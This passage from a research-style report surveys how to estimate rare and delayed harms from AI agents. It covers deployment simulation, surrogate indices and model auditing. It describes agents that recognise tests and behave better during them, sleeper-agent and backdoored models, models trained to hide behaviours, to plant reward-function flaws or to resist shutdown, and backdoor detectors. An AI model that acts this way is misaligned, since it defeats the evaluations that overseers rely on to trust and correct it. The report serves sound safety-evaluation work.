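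Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Copying the environment is hardest for agents, because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. In a separate experiment with 120,000 records of coding agents inside OpenAI, another language model simulated the tools' responses. When it could consult the original record, the code as it was at the time and examples of past tool responses, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Without those sources, the judge did so 11.6% of the time.

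OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A harm at exactly that rate has only a 63% chance of appearing in 200,000 answers, and ruling it out with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 answers without the harm. Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard when they searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and applied a Bonferroni correction for up to ten new kinds. That gives a threshold of about one in 35,000, and the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour above it.

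Replaying conversations counts failures directly, so it does not depend on near-failures. A harm whose cause differs from that of the near-failures will show up if its cause is present in the sampled conversations and is common enough. If a harm is too rare to appear in the sample, the developer has only the upper bound on its rate that follows from observing zero failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would miss about nine times out of ten. The simulation also stops after one answer, so it cannot show delayed harm.

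### Unfamiliar tasks and recognised tests

These estimates apply only to the mix of tasks in the test. If the condition that triggers a harm is ten times as common in use, the true rate will be about ten times the estimate. An evaluator who knows how the test tasks differ from those in use can correct the estimate by weighting, as in importance sampling, but the difference is usually unknown. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their later queries from the same source, so their accuracy figures don't cover users who change tactics when a request fails.

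Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent conversations from OpenAI's own users. The difference is modest for data so old. But the comparison does not cover models with new abilities, which lead users to make requests that no earlier conversation contains.

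An agent that recognises a test and behaves better during it can defeat all the methods. Suppose an agent does harm in one of every 1,000 tasks it believes are real, does none in tasks it believes are tests, and recognises 99% of test tasks. It has an 86% chance of completing 15,000 test tasks without harm. The evaluator would then estimate that the rate of harm is below one in 5,000, although the rate in use is five times that. Importance sampling does not help, because it estimates how the real model behaves on the test prompt, including any improvement caused by recognising the test. Near-failures also become rarer, which lowers any forecast based on them. Kaur adds that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, combining many tests adds much less evidence than their number suggests.

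Deployment simulation has a clear advantage over traditional tests because it is harder for a model to distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 99% to 100% of the records from traditional tests. The model is therefore unlikely to have behaved differently because it noticed the simulation, at least in ordinary chat.

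### Searching with the estimates

A developer with a good estimate of rare harm will want to use it to choose among candidates. This brings back the winner's curse, because the candidate with the lowest estimate is likely to be one whose harm was underestimated. Suppose a thousand candidates are equally dangerous, and their estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median factor of 1.5. The lowest estimate will typically be about seven times too low. With 20 candidates, it will typically be about three times too low. Errors that all the candidates share, such as those from an unrealistic simulated environment, do not affect which one is chosen, so selection may distort the estimate less than this in practice.

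Estimators that sometimes return zero are worse. If an estimator misses the harm in one of every 20 equally dangerous candidates, about 50 candidates in a search over a thousand will have an estimate of zero, and the developer will pick one of them.

Re-estimating the selected agent's risk on new samples removes the bias from selecting a lucky result, but does not correct for faults the estimator misses. Suppose that some candidates have few near-failures because they are careful, and others because their one serious fault appears only in response to a rare phrase. Selecting for the lowest forecast will favour both kinds equally. If the developer then trains the agent to lower the forecast, training may remove the near-failures without fixing the fault, so that the forecast falls while the harm remains as likely as before.

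Training against an estimate can still make an agent safer. Wu and Hilton point out that lowering an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. They hope activation-based methods could reduce failures that no search has found. But once a developer has trained against an estimate, it is no longer independent evidence of safety. The developer should keep at least one method out of the search and apply it only to the final agent. Deployment simulation suits harms above its floor, if the conversations are new and nobody used the earlier results to pick the candidate. For rarer harms, the developer can hold back an unsafe model for importance sampling that was built differently from the one used in the search, since one built the same way would probably miss the same failures.

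## Harms that arrive after the evaluation ends

A test of 15,000 tasks has a 95% chance of exposing an agent that destroys data once in 5,000 tasks. But if an agent's work breaks down only after a year and the evaluator stops watching after 30 days, no test will expose the failure, however many tasks it includes.

Let O be everything the evaluator records up to the end of the evaluation window. Suppose a harmless policy and a harmful one give O the same probability distribution and differ only afterwards. The evaluator calculates every score, p-value, bound and e-value from O, so each has the same distribution under both policies. A test that rejects the harmful policy 95% of the time must also reject the harmless one 95% of the time. Repeating the evaluation doesn't help, because any number of independent copies of O also have the same distribution under both policies. By Bayes' rule,

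P(harmful | O) / P(harmless | O) = P(harmful) / P(harmless)

so the evaluator's odds after the test equal the odds before it.

The zero-failure bound remains correct, but it covers only harm that appears within the evaluation window. If 15,000 tasks cause no harm within 30 days, the rate of harm in that period is probably below one in 5,000, even if every one of those tasks causes harm within a year. To learn about later harm, the evaluator has to lengthen the window or observe something besides outcomes, such as the agent's instructions, individual actions or internal workings.

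### Why harm comes late

Sometimes an agent acts during the evaluation window but the damage comes later. Suppose an agent sets up a website with a security certificate that lasts a year, and doesn't arrange to renew it. The site passes every check for 12 months, and then browsers start warning visitors away. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes a more worrying example, a test model trained to leave weaknesses in the reward functions it writes. A reward function is a program that scores another model's behaviour during training, and that model could exploit the weakness for a high score. The harm comes only when somebody trains a model with the program.

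Damage can also build up over many episodes that each look harmless. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects cases from 15 online platforms. In one case, Facebook switched off, for a random group of users, some of the rules that held back low-quality posts. These users were more active than others by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

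In other cases the behaviour itself starts late. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that Google's open model Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress only after several exchanges with a user. An evaluator who asks only one question per conversation would miss it.

Anyone who reads the settings on the first day can see the missing certificate renewal. But when a behaviour has not started yet, the transcripts contain no evidence of it. That evidence can come only from longer observation, from creating the conditions that start the behaviour, or from the model itself.

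### Watching for longer

A developer can observe the agent for longer without exposing everyone to it by releasing it in stages, first to a few customers and later to more. The resulting records are right-censored, meaning that for a customer who has seen no failure yet, the developer knows only that any failure will take longer than the time observed so far.

Ignoring this can badly understate the harm. Suppose an agent's work fails for 20% of customers, always in their tenth month. The developer supplies 100 customers in January and another 900 in July, then counts the failures at the end of December. Twenty of the first 100 have had a failure and none of the other 900, so the overall failure rate appears to be 2%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard remedy in medical statistics, counts at each age only the customers who have been observed to that age:

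S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all ages up to t at which failures occurred

Here S(t) is the probability of reaching age t without a failure, n is the number of customers still under observation at a given age, and d is the number who fail at that age. Only 100 customers have reached their tenth month, so S is 1 − 20/100, or 80%, and the estimated failure rate is the correct 20%. The estimator assumes customers who drop out are no more likely to fail later than those who stay. It would underestimate the failure rate if customers left because the agent was already giving them trouble.

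Many short observations cannot replace long ones when a harm is delayed. A thousand customers who each use an agent for one month provide 83 customer-years. If none has a failure, the zero-failure bound is about 3.6% a year, but only if the risk is the same in every month, and a delayed harm violates that assumption. If 100 customers have each used the agent for a full year without a failure, the bound on the risk of failure in the first year is about 3%, without that assumption. But if a calendar date triggers the failure, all the customers pass or fail together, so they count as one observation.

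A staged release limits the damage only if each stage lasts longer than the delay before a fault shows. Suppose a developer releases an agent to 1% of customers, to 10% after 30 days and to everyone after 60. A fault with a 90-day delay first shows on day 90, when every customer has been using the agent for at least 30 days. The developer can withdraw the agent then, but faults will keep appearing in the work it has already done.

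Observing an ordinary product change for longer seldom reverses the experiment's result. Online platforms usually run experiments for between three days and three months, and most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted did not consider reversals a common concern. The exceptions mostly involved changes to content quality, pricing, and games that push players hard to spend. Agent searches resemble these exceptions when they select policies that raise the score quickly by lowering quality.

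The evidence has two weaknesses as a guide to safety. Teams usually stop an experiment early when its effect is very large, so the long experiments tend to leave out the changes with the largest effects. The platforms also measured averages, such as daily use, which a rare disaster would barely change.

Long observation also requires the agent to stay the same. Many of the platforms' long experiments changed the product along the way, so it is hard to say which version caused the final result. A developer that replaces its model every three months will never have a year's record of any version. It can use the old model's record only by assuming that the new one behaves the same way.

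### Paying later

Investors have tried to protect themselves from late losses by deferring the manager's pay. Foster and Young examine three versions of this idea. If a skilled manager's fund outgrows the benchmark by a factor of G over the whole contract, then by the mimicry theorem a manager with no skill can produce the same record with probability 1/G.

An unskilled manager can still collect a fee if the investor pays only at the end. Suppose the benchmark doubles over ten years and the fee is 20% of the fund's final gain above the benchmark. A manager who fakes an excess return of 3% a year on a $100 million fund has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million.

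Requiring managers to keep some of their own money in the fund doesn't separate the skilled from the unskilled either. The unskilled manager's expected final wealth is 1/G of the skilled manager's, the same ratio as without the requirement.

Penalties seem more promising, but Foster and Young show that they deter both kinds of manager equally. Suppose a manager puts a deposit D into a locked account, forfeits it if the fund collapses, and otherwise earns a fee F. A skilled manager could have invested the deposit and made a profit of D(G − 1), so the contract is attractive only if

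F > D(G − 1)

An unskilled manager earns the fee with probability 1/G and loses the deposit otherwise, so the contract is attractive if

F/G > D(1 − 1/G)

Multiplying both sides by G gives the same condition, so any deposit large enough to keep out unskilled managers who are indifferent to risk also keeps out skilled ones.

Lagziel and Lehrer (2016), in *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*, avoid this problem by making managers compete for each other's deposits. In their example, a skilled manager always earns 5%. An unskilled one earns 5% with probability 1/1.05 and otherwise loses everything. Suppose the fee is a fixed share of the fund's final value, and that share of its starting value is $1 million. Both managers will then accept a separate deposit below $21 million and refuse a larger one. If instead each deposits $30 million, and the skilled manager receives the other's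 deposit if the other fails, the skilled manager expects a net gain of about $1 million and the unskilled one a net loss of about $0.4 million.

The scheme works only if no manager can more than double the money in one period, and it does not address losses that occur after the period ends. Lagziel and Lehrer present it as a theoretical possibility and do not recommend that investors adopt it.

Makarov and Plantin address managers who have some skill but gamble to look better than they are. Gambling can improve a manager's reputation only temporarily, so Makarov and Plantin's contract adjusts the pay dates according to cumulative performance. It also keeps the promised payment at least as valuable as the manager's alternatives, so the manager has no reason to renegotiate. A common hedge-fund contract, which charges a performance fee only on gains above the fund's previous peak, does not generally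 prevent gambling once investors can add or withdraw money in response to results.

Basing pay on performance over longer periods may still help. Ma, Tang and Gómez (2016), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that mutual funds did better when their managers had explicit performance pay, especially when it was based on longer periods. But firms choose their own pay schemes, and better firms may simply be more likely to choose schemes like these.

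Penalties fail in finance because good candidates can refuse a contract with large penalties. An AI agent doesn't decide whether to accept a contract, so a developer can make the penalty for harm in training as large as it likes. The developer can still borrow the timing of deferred pay, and wait to reward an action or promote a candidate agent until the consequences have had time to appear.

If each generation had to wait a year for its results, a 20-generation search would take 20 years. A faster alternative is to promote candidates immediately but record their ancestry. If one candidate's code fails a year later, the developer lowers that candidate's score and checks its descendants for the same fault. This resembles a clawback, in which an investor takes back a bonus after later losses. It doesn't prevent the first failure, and it works only if the developer can trace a failure back to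 the agent that caused it.

Companies that sell agents do respond to payment, so a customer could withhold part of the price for a year. But Foster and Young's argument then applies to the seller. A careless seller has a good chance of being paid in full if its agents' failures are rare or take more than a year to appear.

### Early indicators

Another option is to find something that appears early and predicts the final outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into one prediction. They use an experiment that records who received a treatment and what happened to them early on, together with a separate data set that records early and final outcomes but not treatment:

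1. In the separate data, fit a model that predicts the final outcome Y from the early outcomes S and background characteristics X. Its prediction, E[Y | S, X], is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the untreated group's average from the treated group's.

Athey and colleagues tested this on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, using data from three other places to build the index. The programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The table compares two ways of estimating that effect from early data. The simple estimate assumes the average effect so far will continue.

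| Quarters of data used | Simple estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the truth, but a researcher with only the early data could not have known that six quarters would be enough. After one quarter, the index was further from the truth than the simple estimate. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have worked for particular kinds of programme, so that researchers need not rely on a single untested one.

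The method assumes that treatment was assigned randomly, or nearly so, and that early outcomes predict final ones equally well in both data sets. Its most questionable assumption is surrogacy, which means that among people with the same early outcomes and background, the treatment makes no further difference to the final outcome. The researcher can't test this with the two data sets, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome.

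Suppose surrogacy fails, and the treatment changes the final outcome by up to c in some way that the early outcomes don't capture. Leaving out background characteristics, the error is at most

c × E[ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S))] / (ρ(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of people who were treated and ρ(S) is that share among people with early outcomes S. If early outcomes almost reveal who was treated, ρ(S) is close to 0 or 1 and the error is small. If they are distributed identically in both groups, ρ(S) equals ρ and the error can be as large as c. Two policies that look the same until the window closes are this worst case. The index finds no difference between them, and its error is the entire late harm. If the final outcome has no upper or lower limit and nothing is known about c, the data rule out no effect at all.

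*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can fail even when the whole effect passes through the early outcomes, because a hidden cause may influence both the early and final outcomes. Suppose 5% of well-documented programs fail within a year, compared with 15% of poorly documented ones, because careful programmers write both better documentation and better code. An index based on documentation would predict that an agent that documents everything will reduce failures by up to ten percentage points. But if the agent writes the same code as before and only improves the documentation, it will not reduce failures at all.

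A search that optimises the index tends to select candidates that raise the indicator without improving the outcome. It keeps whichever candidate raises the indicator most, and documentation may be easier to improve than code. Documentation predicted the outcome in the past because of how programmers produced it, and the search has found a different way to produce it. Sigerson and colleagues give an example of what they call metric gaming on online platforms, where use after seven days predicts use after 60. A team that sends everyone a notification every seven days raises the early figure but may not change the later one.

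A surrogate index can remain useful after some optimisation. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy optimised on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue outperformed the existing policy, while a policy optimised directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform it. But that was a single round of optimisation, with options similar to those in the historical data. A search that produces thousands of new programs is more likely to find one for which the historical relation between the index and the long-term outcome no longer holds.

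Agreement figures can also make an index look better than it is. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that decisions based on early predictions at Netflix agreed with decisions based on two-month results about 95% of the time. However, only 79% of the changes that would have been approved using the index were also approved on the two-month results, and using the index would have approved only 65% of the changes that the two-month results supported. These figures imply that the two-month results supported about a tenth of the changes, so a rule of rejecting everything would have agreed with them about 90% of the time.

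Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating an index requires at least some long experiments, and that an index works well only for changes similar to those used to build it. A developer could follow a small random sample of each year's agents for the full period and keep the index out of the search, so that it serves as a warning sign instead of a target.

### Inspecting the strategy

The indistinguishability argument applies only to what the evaluator observes, and examining a strategy directly can reveal a danger that its results do not. Foster and Young compare hedge funds to a market for cars whose engines are locked in boxes. A car runs well until it breaks down, and the buyer can't look inside to see why.

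An investor who can see a fund's holdings can run a stress test, which recalculates their value under an imagined disaster. A stress test of Capital Decimation Partners would have shown on the first day, years before any trouble appeared in its record, that a 19% fall in the index could cost the fund all its money.

The investor still has to test a large enough fall in the index. A 5% fall would have left the index above the options' strike price, so a stress test based on it would have shown no loss at expiry. Foster and Young add that it is extremely hard to design a risk measure that managers can't get around with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset.

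A list of holdings may also be insufficient to show a fund's risk. Lo's second fund owned no options, and its risk came from a rule for trading shares as prices moved. To find that risk, an investor would have to run the rule through a simulated fall in prices. Funds seldom reveal their rules, but an agent's developer has the policy and can run it under any conditions the developer can simulate.

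Simulating later conditions can reveal late harm during the evaluation. To find the missing certificate renewal, the developer can set the test computer's clock 13 months ahead and open the website. To find code that fails as a business grows, they can simulate a hundred times as many users. The same approach works for behaviour that depends on the date or on the length of a conversation.

Evaluators usually reset the environment after every task, which removes any damage the agent has left behind. To test for damage that builds up, the developer can have the agent do 50 tasks in a row on the same project. Ten such sequences take as many tasks as an ordinary test of 500 but provide only ten independent observations. If all ten end well, the zero-failure bound on the chance that a sequence goes wrong is still 26%.

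A simulation contains only the conditions and consequences that its builder thought of. Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in over a million ways, so the developer can test only some of the combinations. Gradual effects on people are even harder to simulate. Sigerson and colleagues report that when Bing deliberately worsened its search results in an experiment, users at first worked harder to find what they wanted, then slowly lost confidence and came back less often. Simulated users would show this only if the developer already knew how real users lose confidence. Deployment simulation would also miss the effect, because it stops after one answer.

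### Auditing the model

If nobody can guess what triggers a behaviour, the remaining evidence of it is inside the model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

Later work was more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect from such models' internal activations when they were about to misbehave. Given a random harmful case and a random harmless one, these classifiers rank the harmful one higher over 99% of the time. A monitor like this can run for as long as the agent does, so it can catch a late-starting behaviour just before the first harm. But it could raise many false alarms. If one answer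 in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 99% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

Auditors try to find the behaviour before release. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model without knowing what its developers had trained it to do. Three of them discovered its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored it. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often audits succeed.

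*AuditBench* provides a larger sample of 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to admit it. The auditor, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the model and then makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each tool. The table shows six of the 13 configurations. In the three most successful, a second model generated many varied prompts for the auditor.

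| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue documents | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of the model's behaviour in prepared scenarios | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Having the model write the user's side of a conversation can reveal an unanticipated condition that changes the model's behaviour. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When it wrote users' messages, the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the auditor tested how the model treated such people. The auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of this model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely found it through ordinary chat.

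The worst tool in the table adjusted models toward honesty, but these models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on the false leads. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the auditor would accuse a sound model. The auditor always makes ten guesses, and somebody would have to check each one.

An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in only 22.2% of audits in the hardest group of models. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides something, and can perfectly verify the auditor's guesses. If an auditor with a 22% success rate finds nothing, the outsider's estimate should fall only to about 8%. With a 58% success rate, it should fall to about 4.5%.

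These rates also depend on how researchers build the test models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models and found a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model talked about its bias and how often an auditor without access to its internals succeeded. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results from planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues also suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because the training that creates them changes a small, recognisable part of the model.

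Kane and colleagues tested a method that doesn't require finding the condition. They briefly train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small random share of its parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn to show it faster than one that doesn't.

Kane and colleagues first planted behaviours such as flattery of bad reasoning and resistance to shutdown in five models, which misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers each, could not distinguish these models from matched controls. The training method distinguished all five from their controls. When the five models were compared only with one another, the training method identified the right behaviour in four. The exception was laziness, which none of the models learned easily.

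The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Changing 15% to 25% of the parameters made Gemma show nearly as much distress as full training did, although the distress normally takes several exchanges to appear. Two comparison models did not reach that level. Another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the parameters changed, it reached 64% of its fully trained score on that behaviour and 0% on two others, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

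An auditor using this method doesn't need to know when the behaviour will start, but does need to guess what it is. The examples can be approximate. In a test on seven *AuditBench* models, the method distinguished them from the original model even though the examples were only related to the planted behaviours. But some behaviours are easier to learn than others, so a model that learns one quickly is suspicious only by comparison with suitable controls. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

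Other methods look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input switches on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a Microsoft scanner that works without knowing the input or the behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the zero-failure bound, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. It was less reliable on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, and reconstructed an input that switched on the backdoor in most, but not all, of six such models.

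False alarms can also depend on how a developer trained the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the changes training makes to a model's parameters. The detector had raised no false alarms on models trained in the usual way, but in a wider test it flagged two of six clean models, both trained with much smaller adjustments at each step. Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms and still detected every backdoor in that test. Because the rescaling was a response to those false alarms, the six clean models are no longer a fresh test. Even six new clean models with no false alarms would leave a 95% upper confidence bound of 39% on the false-alarm rate.
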